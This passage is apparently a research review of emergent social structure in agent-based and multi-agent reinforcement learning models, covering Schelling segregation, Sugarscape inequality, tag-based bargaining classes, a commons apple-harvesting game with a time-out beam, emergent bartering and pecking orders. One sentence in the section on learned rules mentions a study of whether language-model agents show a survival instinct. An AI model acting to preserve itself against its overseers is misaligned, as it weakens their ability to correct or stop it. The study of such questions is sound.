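In computer versions of the model, measurements of segregation can easily mislead. *Schelling's model of spatial segregation* discusses a result in which segregation seemed to weaken once agents demanded more than 65% like neighbours. Such agents seldom find a square that satisfies them, so they keep moving for a long time, and the experimenters had stopped every run after a fixed number of steps. If the runs had continued until every agent was satisfied, the share of like neighbours would have been at least as high as the agents demanded.

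### Unequal wealth on the Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented Sugarscape in their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Its agents need food and have no preferences about their neighbours. *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* describes the version they used to study wealth. The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Each cell has a fixed maximum amount of sugar, from 0 in the desert to 4 on two peaks, and its sugar grows back by one unit per step up to that maximum.

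The simulation has 250 agents. At each step, an agent looks along the grid lines as far as its vision allows, moves to the unoccupied cell with the most sugar (the nearest one if several tie) and takes all its sugar. The agent then burns a fixed amount, its metabolism, and keeps the rest. If it has none left, it dies. Agents vary in vision (1 to 6 cells), metabolism (1 to 4 units) and maximum age (60 to 100 steps). Each agent that dies is replaced by a new one with random abilities and 5 to 25 units of sugar.

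The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference in wealth between two randomly chosen agents, divided by average wealth. It is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one agent in a large population owns everything. Wealth distributed uniformly between 5 and 25 has a coefficient of about 0.22. *Sugarscape* (Quinqueton, 2004), a set of lecture slides on the book, reports that the coefficient rose from 0.230 to 0.503 over the run. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* replicated the model and found that median wealth was about 20 units after 200 steps, while the richest agent had more than 150.

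Most of the skew comes from differences in age and in how much sugar agents save per step. If two agents start with 15 units and collect 3 per step, one that burns 1 per step has 35 units at age 10 and 175 at age 80, while one that burns 3 still has 15. Agents that burn more than they collect soon die, and newcomers with little sugar replace them. At any moment, the population therefore contains many agents with little sugar and a few old ones that burn little and have far more.

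Epstein and Axtell gave their Sugarscape agents unequal abilities, but inequality can emerge without them. Stevenson (2021), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, found significant inequality among identical foragers on a landscape that offered all of them the same opportunities. His result doesn't measure how much unequal abilities contribute to the inequality in Sugarscape, because the two models also differ in that his agents reproduce.

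It is less clear whether the result is social structure. One can rank the agents by wealth, but no agent observes another's wealth or gives way to a richer one. The movement rule does not even use the agent's own wealth. The agents affect one another only by occupying cells and eating sugar, so doubling one agent's wealth mid-run would not change any other agent's next move. The rich do not form a lasting group either, because this version has no inheritance. *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* proves that the long-run distribution of wealth is the same whatever the starting state.

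### How a meaningless tag comes to mark a class

History matters much more in the third simulation. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000), Axtell, Epstein and Young have agents meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of it without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to no more than 100 percent, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

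| First agent's demand | Second demands 70 | Second demands 50 | Second demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| 30 | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

Every agent remembers what its last *m* opponents demanded and assumes that the next one will behave like a random draw from that memory. If *h*, *k* and *l* are the remembered shares of high, medium and low demands, the expected payoffs are

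demand 70: 70*l*  demand 50: 50(*k* + *l*)  demand 30: 30.

The agent makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability ε it chooses at random instead. Demanding 30 always succeeds, so an agent stops demanding an equal split once more than 40% of its remembered opponents have demanded 70.

Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a visible tag, dark or light, which affects neither its abilities nor its payoffs, and had agents keep separate memories of dark and light opponents. Suppose a light agent remembers ten dark opponents, of whom five demanded 70, three demanded 50 and two demanded 30. It expects to earn 14 by demanding 70, 25 by demanding 50 and 30 by demanding 30, so it demands 30. A dark agent that remembers two light opponents demanding 70, two demanding 50 and six demanding 30 expects to earn 42, 40 and 30 from the same three demands, so it demands 70.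 Its light opponent remembers this demand and becomes more likely to submit to the next dark agent, and each submission encourages the dark agents to demand more.

In one run with 50 agents of each tag, a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2, this process took 225 periods to produce two classes. Agents with the same tag mostly split the pie equally. When a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent usually got 70 and the light one 30. In another run, which started from a different random state, the dark agents again dominated the light ones, but the light agents failed to agree among themselves and often wasted the pie. In a third run, equal division prevailed both within and between the two groups.

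Once the classes exist, each agent's behaviour makes sense given everyone else's. A light agent that demanded 50 from a dark one would get nothing, and a dark agent that demanded 50 from a light one would get 20 less than it does now. Axtell and colleagues call this pattern a discriminatory norm. It is closer to a convention, since no agent punishes another for departing from it, but unlike the convention of passing on the left, it favours one group.

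The designers made classes possible by letting agents see tags and sort their memories by tag. Populations without tags never developed lasting classes. They either settled on equal division or fell into a "fractious" state, in which agents switched between high and low demands and received only about a quarter of the pie on average. Chance events early in the run determine which group ends up on top, because the rule and the payoffs treat dark and light agents identically.

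In theory, such accidents do not last. Axtell and colleagues show that with long memories, much larger populations and rare random choices, the system eventually spends most of its time near equal division. But getting there can take a very long time. With ten untagged agents and ε = 0.1, leaving the fractious state took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 opponents, and the time grew exponentially with memory length. Escapes from the class system were so rare, even with ten agents of each tag, that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure the time systematically. A population might therefore stay unequal for as long as anyone ran the simulation, despite the long-run result.

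### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Epstein's *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) turned this way of working into a general view of explanation, with the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, to explain a social pattern one has to place agents in a suitable environment, give them simple local rules and see whether the pattern forms. Proving that the pattern is an equilibrium may explain why it persists, but not how a population reached it. In Schelling's line, for example, alternation and solid blocks are both stable, so one has to follow the moves to see why blocks form.

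Under the motto, growing a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for explaining it. Epstein says that a rule which generates a pattern is only a candidate explanation, and possibly a weak one. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern in an order no real fern follows, starting with the tip, then adding a few outer branches and later a piece of root. A failure to grow the pattern can be more informative. Epstein and his collaborators simulated the Anasazi, who vanished from an Arizona valley around 1300, using only rules about farming and the environment. The simulated population crashed at about the right time but did not disappear, which suggests that something besides food supply drove the last people out.

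The main objection is that many different rules can produce the same pattern, and Schelling's own paper contains an example. On one board, each agent wanted three neighbours of its own colour in the eight surrounding squares and treated neighbours of the other colour like empty squares. Just over 75% of neighbours ended up alike, and 38% of the agents had no neighbour of the other colour. When agents instead insisted on not being outnumbered, the figures were just over 80% and about 40%. It would be hard to tell from the finished boards alone which agents minded being in a minority.

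The difficulty is worse with real cities, where very different reasons for moving could produce the same level of segregation. *SocioVerse2* (2026) puts Chicago's Black–White dissimilarity index at 0.835 in the 2010 census, which means that about 84% of either group would have had to move to even out the city's tracts. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and conceded that individual choice might rank third in importance. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) concludes more cautiously that preferences alone could segregate a city, which is not evidence that they did.

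Epstein argued that researchers should choose between rival rules by studying individual behaviour, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. He added that most of the social sciences would be fortunate to have several working rules to choose from. Finding any rule that worked was a reasonable priority in 1999, but researchers have since begun to look for rivals deliberately. *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* (2024) discusses using software to find alternative rules for patterns that already have an accepted theory. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) holds a simulated world fixed and compares candidate mechanisms within it. Such comparisons can rank the proposed rules but can't rule out others that nobody has thought of.

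The objection matters less when the question is about an artificial society itself. Schelling wrote the rule that moves his symbols, so nobody has to infer why they move. The objection applies again when training produces the rule, because researchers may know the reward and the resulting pattern without knowing what the agents are responding to.

### From fixed rules to learned ones

Hand-written agents differ in how much they optimise. Schelling's basic agents do not optimise. They accept any square that is good enough and stay there as long as it remains so, even if a better one is free. A Sugarscape agent takes the most sugar it can see at each step, but it never plans ahead or tries to become richer than others. The bargainers are closest to the learning agents of earlier examples, because they maximise the expected payoff of their next bargain and revise their expectations after each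 one, although the rule that turns their memories into demands is fixed.

In Sugarscape, the population's average traits can improve even though no individual agent improves. Quinqueton reports that in a version where no new agents were added, average vision rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and average metabolism fell from 2.5 to 1.8, because poor foragers starved.

In the bargaining model, optimisation explains inequality less readily than it explains why agents avoid clashing demands. A 70–30 split and a 50–50 split both use the whole pie, so they would have the same total score. The run with a divided lower class is worse for the group because it wastes many pies, but it can persist while every agent keeps choosing what looks best from its own experience.

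When agents learn, the designers specify a reward and let the agents work out which moves to make. Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales (2019), in *Segregation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Agent Based Modeling*, used this approach in a world based on Schelling's. Two types of agent lived on a 50-by-50 grid, and each type shared a neural network that estimated the future reward of each possible move. An agent earned 1 whenever one of its own type came into view and lost 1 whenever one of the other type did. It could also "hunt" an agent of the other type, which killed the loser and gave the winner an extra step of life and a bonus of 0, 25, 50 or 75, depending on the experiment.

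With no bonus, the agents formed segregated patches. As the bonus rose, the types mixed. Both results follow closely from the reward, which directly favours being near like agents, and a bonus of 25 equals the reward for 25 like agents coming into view. The effect of age is more interesting because age is not part of the reward. With higher bonuses, the hunters were much younger than the average agent, and older agents tended to live in segregated areas. Sert and colleagues describe this as an internal hierarchy in which the young go out to hunt while their elders stay behind. In this report's terms it would be a division of labour, since they did not show that any agent yields to another.

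The agents may not have learned different roles for different ages. Hunting kills agents where the types mix, so the survivors there, including the hunters, would be younger on average even if age had no effect on any agent's policy. Sert and colleagues also found that the oldest agents lived longer when the bonus was high, which they took as a sign that some agents stayed out of the hunt. But each win lengthens the winner's life, so successful hunters could also explain this result. The networks received each agent's remaining lifetime as an input, and retraining them without it would help to show whether the agents' roles depended on age.

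The paper also reports a correlation of 0.4 between segregation and median age across US census tracts, and treats it as confirmation of the simulated pattern. The hunting among simulated agents has no counterpart in census tracts, so the agreement is another case of different processes producing similar patterns.

Language models can replace the hand-written rule without any training in the simulated world. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) puts them into an otherwise standard Schelling model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) places eight models in a Sugarscape-style world where agents die when their energy runs out, and does not instruct them to survive. Any self-preservation they show could still come from their earlier training.

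## Learning agents harvesting a shared resource: exclusion, inequality and trade

The foragers of Sugarscape move by a fixed rule and cannot keep one another off the sugar. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave foragers a way to exclude one another and let them learn whether to use it. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a grazing pasture, is hard to close to outsiders, and each user leaves less for the others. In simple economic models, self-interested users ruin the resource, though human communities often avoid this.

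### A game with apples and a beam

In the main experiment, twelve agents gather apples on an open grid for 1,000 steps before the game resets. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and nothing for anything else. Apples grow back only near other apples, and the chance that one reappears on a harvested square depends on how many are left within two squares.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
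|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Suppose five apple squares form a cross, far from any others. An agent that picks two apples, and afterwards only what grows back, gets about one apple every ten steps, or roughly 100 per episode, while an agent that picks all five gets only those five. The agents in the experiment valued reward 1% less for each step of delay, so after the first two apples, the steady supply is worth about 10 apples now, compared with 3 for taking the rest. But the supply lasts only until another agent strips the patch. If the chance of that is more than about 2.4% per step, the agent does better by taking the last three apples itself.

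An agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The paper gives the beam's length as 10 squares for the main run and 20 in the appendix. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the victim misses the apples it would have collected in those 25 steps, and the shooter loses the time it spent aiming.

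Each agent sees a coloured image of the squares up to 20 ahead and 10 to either side. It sees itself in blue and every other agent in red, so it can't tell its rivals apart by sight. This makes ties or grudges between particular agents unlikely.

Each agent learned separately, by a method called deep Q-learning (DQN). A small neural network estimates how much future reward each of the eight actions will bring. After every step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

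reward received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next view.

The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random actions that fell from 100% to 10% during training.

### Measuring the group

Perolat and colleagues needed to describe the group as well as its members, so they defined four measures. In an episode of *T* steps with *N* agents, let Rᵢ be the number of apples agent *i* collects and tᵢ the average step at which it collects them. Then, averaged over episodes,

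efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

sustainability = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N

peace = (NT − total steps agents spend in time-out) / T.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. With twelve agents, it ranges from 1, if all collect the same amount, down to 1/12, if one collects everything. Sustainability is about 500 if agents pick apples steadily throughout the episode, and about 100 if they pick them all at an even rate in the first 200 steps. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so each hit lowers it by 0.025. None of the four measures is part of any agent's reward.

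The measures need to be read together. A group that picks every apple on its map in the first minute can still score as perfectly equal, and the sustainability measure gives an agent that picked one apple as much weight as one that picked a hundred.

### From plenty to depletion to conflict

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Twelve agents on a large map went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

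For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wander and pick apples they come across. The stock stays healthy, and efficiency is close to its peak. The agents find no use for the beam and fire it less and less, so peace rises. Part of that rise may occur because the agents act at random less often, since an agent acting at random fires on one step in eight.

The agents then become good at finding apples, and the group's harvest collapses. By about step 500 of an episode they have picked every apple on the map, so none can grow back. At the low point they collect less than half as many apples as they did when they acted at random.

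Recovery begins around episode 1,500 with fighting over scarce apples. When few are left, an agent that uses its beam to remove a rival standing beside an apple can take it a moment later, soon enough for trial and error to connect the reward to the shot. The agents then learn to fire when apples are less scarce, and eventually when they are fairly plentiful. Peace keeps falling, but efficiency and sustainability climb back to slightly above their original levels, because agents in time-out do not eat. Keeping three of the twelve agents out of play on average takes 120 hits per episode. In a control run without the beam, sustainability ends considerably lower, and the agents often exhaust the apples before the episode ends.

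The results do not indicate that agents targeted those that overharvested, and shooting a restrained rival frees just as many apples. The fighting therefore does not appear to be a punishment for greed.

Optimising for apples also leads agents to fight more than is best for the group. Perolat and colleagues varied the number of trained taggers, which use the beam, and non-taggers, which do not, in each group. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture, so any agent choosing between the two policies would choose to tag. But average reward was highest when seven agents did not tag.

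### From exclusion to territory

In a second experiment on the open map, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples than they did. The apples in its territory lasted, while the other eleven agents depleted the stock elsewhere.

In summarising the 2017 result, *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. That explanation fits the open map where everyone could fire, but it fits the lone tagger less well, because a stock lasts only if whoever is harvesting leaves some of it. In the cross of five apples, restraint becomes worthwhile once the chance of a raid drops below 2.4% per step. An agent with a beam can lower that chance, so exclusion probably came first and made restraint worthwhile.

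Perolat and colleagues then let all twelve agents fire again and used four new maps. Walls divided three of the maps into regions, each of which held apples. On the first, every region had a single entrance. The second had the same walls, but the apples in one corner stood closer together and so grew back faster. The third had two extra entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls.

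Rewards were more unequal where a region had only one entrance, because the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but never did on the map with one rich corner. With more entrances or no walls, learning early brought no lasting advantage. The agents start with the same abilities and learning method, so the lasting winner on the map with the rich corner owed its position to luck in early training, much as chance decided which tag came to dominate in the bargaining model of Axtell and colleagues.

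### Later runs of the commons game

Whether the recovery happens depends on how the agents learn. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the tragedy and the gradual recovery with DQN, though in a single run. When they switched to PPO, now the more common method, the agents stayed in the tragedy phase under every setting tried, even with prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues suspect this is because PPO learns only from recent play, so it has no examples of other behaviour once every agent is greedy, while DQN also trains on stored experience. They did not test this by giving PPO such a store.

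In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), independent agents of another type failed in the same way. Their total reward peaked early, then fell well below that peak and stayed there. Equality was high under every method, including those that overharvested.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on three maps: an open one, one with two rooms that have one entrance each, and one with two rooms that have two entrances each. They also varied how much reward an agent gets when another agent harvests an apple, from none (individual reward) to as much as it gets for harvesting one itself (common reward).

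| Value of another agent's apple, relative to one's own | Average return, open map | One entrance per room | Two entrances per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

With purely individual reward, walls made almost no difference, and the agents left fewer than two apples on every map. Walls mattered most when agents cared a little about one another. Guo and colleagues suggest that walls slow overharvesting even if no agent guards a room. One greedy agent can ruin the open map for everybody, but in a walled map it has to find the door to the other room after emptying the first.

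These runs do not exactly repeat the 2017 experiment. The beam in *SocialJax* makes a rival respawn, so a hit may barely reduce the number of harvesters. The main training curves also come from agents that share one network, which makes it harder for any of them to specialise as an owner. Still, the result shows that a defensible room and a beam are not enough to produce a sustainable territory.

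In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit likewise moves a rival to a random place. The stock of apples fell early in training and then recovered, and the agents kept apples on the map to the end of each episode. However, their training objective included fairness, so task reward alone did not produce this restraint.

The beam can also make things worse. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained agents with added social motives on a version of the game for 14 million frames, twice the usual length. Most barely changed in the second half of training, but one type collapsed into beam fights in a setting that encouraged less random exploration.

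### How much the beam and the walls already contain

The beam's only effect is to exclude agents, so the designers built in the possibility of exclusion and set its duration at 25 steps. They did not reward agents for using the beam, and the agents at first learned not to use it. The control run shows that recovery in the 2017 game depended on the beam, but the PPO runs of Caftory and colleagues show that a beam of the same kind does not guarantee recovery.

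The beam's contribution on the open map is less clear. It may have helped only by reducing the number of harvesters, or agents may also have defended particular places. Removing agents at random, at the same rate, would help to separate these explanations. If the stock recovered equally well, the smaller population would be enough to explain the recovery without any social structure.

In both territorial experiments, the designers fixed part of the arrangement. The lone tagger found its own borders, but it was the only agent the designers had made able to defend any. On the walled maps, the designers drew the borders but did not choose the owners. The evidence from those maps is also less direct, because it consists of rewards rather than measurements of who stayed where. On maps without walls where every agent could fire, Perolat and colleagues describe conflict rather than territories.

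### Bartering and local prices

An agent benefits from excluding a rival when both want the same apples. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes a world in which each agent instead wants what another can easily produce. Five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers move around a grid of fruit trees for 1,000 steps. An Apple Farmer on a ripe apple tree always harvests two apples in one step, but on a ripe banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step of harvesting two bananas. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, the two fruits are swapped.

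An Apple Farmer therefore waits 20 steps on average at a banana tree for fruit worth 16. At an apple tree it gets two apples in one step, worth 2 if it eats them and 16 if it can swap each for a banana. Even trading three apples for one banana is a good deal.

To trade, a player posts an offer such as "2 apples for 1 banana", with up to three of each fruit. When two players within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit automatically. If several partners are available, it selects the one with the most generous offer. Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents, each with its own network, using a method called V-MPO.

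The agents soon specialised in the fruit they harvested well and traded for the other. They exchanged one apple for one banana when both kinds of tree were equally common, and three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common. The reward did not fix these prices, since both sides would have been better off trading at any permitted price than eating the fruit they produced easily.

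Johanson and colleagues then laid out an apple-rich region and a banana-rich region with a neutral region between them. They left the borders open, built walls thin enough to trade across, or built walls too thick to trade across.

| Borders | Price of an apple in bananas, apple-rich region | Neutral region | Banana-rich region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin walls | 0.67 to 1 | about 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
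| Thick walls | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

The prices behind thick walls are the lowest and highest that the list of offers allows. Without that limit they might have moved further apart.

When the experimenters kept the thin walls and removed three-quarters of the trees from the neutral region, prices on the two sides diverged and some neutral agents became merchants, carrying fruit between them. For example, an agent could sell two apples for three bananas at one border, then spend one banana on three apples at the other, ending with two bananas and an extra apple. Four of the eight neutral agents learned this early enough to get about half of the fruit they specialised in by buying it, and a fifth agent began late in training. The merchants among the Apple Farmers earned 22% more than the other neutral Apple Farmers, and those among the Banana Farmers earned 32% more than the other neutral Banana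 Farmers.

Nobody specified the merchant role, and agents with identical abilities in the same region differed in whether they took it up. This makes the merchants a stronger case of emergent division of labour than the farming, which follows closely from the agents' fixed skills and tastes. But no merchants appeared when the neutral region kept half or more of its trees. None appeared without walls either, even in a run where prices differed between regions.

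### What trade needed before it could appear

Johanson and colleagues wanted to build in as little as possible, and they report what happened when they took features away or changed them.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Virtually no trade |
| No hunger penalty, and farmers cannot harvest the other fruit at all | Trade appears, but later |
| Actions for dropping or giving fruit replace offers | Agents almost never use them |
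| Swaps happen only when two offers match exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 runs, and erratic prices in others |
| Each step of movement costs 1 instead of 0.25 | Trade largely disappears |
| An older learning method, A2C, replaces V-MPO | No trade, and many agents never learn to feed themselves |

The effect of hunger is the least obvious, since trained agents almost never go hungry. An agent loses 1 reward per step once it has gone 30 steps without eating, so it has a reason to gather fruit it can harvest reliably and to carry some in reserve. It then has fruit to offer when it tries out the trading actions. Without the penalty, Apple Farmers spend their time waiting for bananas and immediately eat whatever they get, so they seldom have anything to trade.

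Without the automatic swap, an agent that hands over an apple would gain nothing unless the other agent had already learned to give something back, and the other agent would have no reason to learn that first. In human societies, property and custom help make such exchanges safe. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that they built the swap in and did not explain how it could arise.

The researchers also tried identical agents, with apples and bananas growing in separate places. In their experience, such agents learn to gather everything for themselves much more readily than they learn to trade, even when trading would earn more reward. So the researchers gave the agents reasons to trade and a safe way to do it, and the agents worked out the prices, the meeting places and the role of merchant themselves.

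Johanson and colleagues then added an action that accepts the best nearby offer, and a division of labour in bargaining emerged that nobody seems to have been looking for. In all 14 runs, which differed in how common each tree was, one type of farmer ended up making all the offers and the other type only accepted them. In 11 of the 12 runs where one fruit was rarer, the farmers who produced it made the offers, and prices always shifted in favour of the type making the offers. The rules did not impose these roles, since any agent could have made offers. However, each setting was run only once, and the experimenters' explanation, that always accepting is easier to learn than choosing among 18 offers, is still a hypothesis.

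### Markets since 2022

Newer environments still have much of the same structure built in. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) gives its agents trading actions that work at any distance and assigns each agent to specialise as a miner, forager or warrior. The sellers in *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (2025) learn their prices and settle into stable trading patterns shaped by transport costs, but the designers provide the auction that matches them with buyers.

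In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) removed the automatic swap, so an agent that receives an offer can take the goods and deliver nothing. Their 18 language-model agents barter three goods. The reasons to trade are still built in, because each agent can produce only one good and benefits only from the other two. The agents also get a record of how each partner has behaved, and earlier training has presumably taught them what trade is. Mediation, in which agents can hand a trade to a neutral party run by the software, was the most resilient of the eight arrangements compared. One of the mediator's options is to make both sides deliver exactly what they promised, which in effect restores the automatic swap.

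*Diagon* (2026) leaves roles more open, letting its language-model agents post paid jobs or take them without assigning either role. Over time, some model families came to mostly buy work and others to mostly sell it, and pairs that traded in both directions became far more common than chance would predict. Because the roles followed model families, they may reflect earlier training as much as interactions in the market. The two-way pairs are better evidence of lasting ties, provided the chance estimate accounts for some agents trading more than others.

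## Rank among learning agents: pecking orders and a box-pushing team

In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, every rival looked like the same red square, so no agent could learn to yield to one rival but not another. In two later experiments, agents could tell one another apart, and researchers reported that a hierarchy emerged in both. In one, agents compete for a resource, and the hierarchy is based on who yields to whom, which biologists call dominance. In the other, agents share a task, and the hierarchy is based on how much the others' actions depend on an agent's position and speed, so an agent can rank high without any other agent yielding to it.

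### A contest between hawks and doves

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the game of Chicken to model a contest over something only one animal can have, such as a piece of food. In the game, two agents choose at the same time between hawk (fight) and dove (yield).

| First agent's choice | Second plays dove | Second plays hawk |
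|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Their version, Chicken Coop, has six agents. In each episode, the environment divides them at random into three pairs, and each pair plays one round. An agent observes only its opponent's number. It cannot see the other pairs' contests, and its only record of earlier rounds is what training has changed in its neural network. Each agent has its own network and trains with PPO on its own payoffs.

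If an opponent plays hawk with probability *h*, playing hawk against it earns 5 − 15*h* on average and playing dove earns −2*h*, so hawk is better as long as *h* is below 5/13, or about 38%. Two agents that both play hawk that often are in balance, but as with the coin toss in the two-job game, any small disturbance makes their strategies diverge.

Each pair should therefore end up with one hawk and one dove, who together earn 3 per round, while two doves earn nothing. The agents could share the 3 equally by taking turns, but an agent that sees only its opponent's number cannot know whose turn it is. The payoffs and the limited view make it very likely that one agent in each pair will yield, but they don't determine which one or what pattern the 15 pairs form.

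### From fifteen pairs to one order

Rachum and colleagues took their measures from research on animals. An agent's aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness in their rounds together is higher by more than 0.55. The pair's rapport is the absolute difference between their aggressiveness in those rounds, so it is 1 if one agent always plays hawk and the other never does. An agent that completely dominates *k* of its five opponents has an overall aggressiveness of *k*/5, and the trained agents did settle at roughly evenly spaced levels.

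The researchers trained 300 populations, which formed 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest were linear, with each agent dominating all those ranked below it.

Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, give a null model for such orders. If a coin toss decides who dominates in each pair, the probability that *n* animals form a linear hierarchy is

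n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

For six agents this is 720/32,768, or about 2.2%, so the pairs in Chicken Coop cannot have settled independently. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network against all five opponents. If it learns that playing hawk works against one of them, it will probably try hawk more often against the others. Giving each agent a separate probability of playing hawk against each opponent would test this. If the explanation is right, linear hierarchies should become rare.

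Which agent holds which rank seems to be pure chance. If each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared once, the other 283 populations produced 231 different linear orders. Drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible orders gives about 234 different ones on average. Changing the random seed therefore changes the agents' ranks, but they still form a nearly linear pecking order.

Even within a run, the order lasts only if agents learn slowly. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for several generations and then moved to another.

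### Recognition and the comparison with animals

Rachum and colleagues tested whether agents need to recognise one another by sometimes replacing the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 noise levels, and rapport rose as recognition became more accurate. Zafeiris and Vicsek (2017), in *Why we live in hierarchies*, consider recognition necessary for dominance in animals too, because each animal has to remember whom it has beaten.

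Some inequality could form even if agents couldn't recognise each other. Suppose two agents always play hawk and the other four always play dove. A hawk earns 2 per round on average and would earn −0.4 by switching, while a dove earns −0.8 and would earn −1 by switching, so no agent gains by changing. This population has an upper and a lower class but no ranking within either, because an agent that can't recognise its opponents can't choose to play hawk against some and dove against others.

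Chase and Lindquist describe an experiment with cichlid fish in which, as in Chicken Coop, the identity of a group's members did not determine its dominance order. Researchers let the fish establish dominance, separated them for two weeks so that they forgot one another, and reunited them. Among fish that met in isolated pairs, the same one dominated again in 94% of pairs. In groups of four, this happened in only 75% of pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different order the second time.

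However, hens seem to reach linear orders by a different process. In 14 groups of four hens, a cycle among three hens lasted an average of 5.2 interactions, while an arrangement of three without a cycle lasted 54.3. Chase and Lindquist suspect that animals correct cycles by watching one another's fights and drawing inferences. Chicken Coop agents cannot do this because they never see fights between other agents.

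Rachum and colleagues also compared populations of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to belong to a cycle. The researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make the two as similar as possible, which weakens the comparison. The pattern also needs little explanation, because even random upsets would involve the two ends in fewer cycles. In a linear order of 12, reversing the relationship between two agents who are two ranks apart creates a cycle of three neighbouring ranks. Of the ten possible cycles of this kind, the top and bottom ranks each belong to only one, while a middle rank belongs to three.

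### Passing the order to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues then asked whether a pecking order can outlast most of its members. They trained ten populations and moved up to four agents from each into new populations, where untrained agents took over the remaining numbers. They measured the share of relationships between newcomers that ran in the same direction as those between the previous holders of the same numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

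The experienced agents can teach the order without being able to describe it. An experienced agent treats number 3 as it always has, whoever now holds that number. If the old number 3 outranked it, it plays dove against the new one, which learns to play hawk. It plays hawk against the numbers it used to dominate, and their new holders learn to yield.

This explains how newcomers learn their rank relative to the experienced agents, but the measure concerns the newcomers' relationships with one another. The newcomers probably apply what they learned to each other, for the same reason that pecking orders tend to be linear. Two experienced agents divide the old ranking into three bands: above both, between them and below both. Newcomers from different bands would reproduce the old order, while those in the same band would settle theirs by chance. Half of the newcomer pairs fall within a band,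 averaged over all possible positions of the two experienced agents, so this account predicts that 75% of the relationships match on average, with a median of five out of six. This is close to what the researchers found.

The transplant also meets the test of control suggested by Boschetti and Gray, which is whether a pattern affects what happens inside the system. The other agents treat a newcomer differently depending only on which number it holds, so rank affects behaviour.

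Rachum and colleagues describe the hawk play of dominant agents as a punishment that enforces the hierarchy. Rebelling does lower a subordinate's payoff from −2 to −10. But the dominant agent chooses hawk before it knows about the rebellion and would have chosen it anyway, so it is not responding to the subordinate's action. The pecking order is therefore closer to a convention than to a norm, and like the class system of Axtell and colleagues, it favours some agents over others.

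### Three agents and a box

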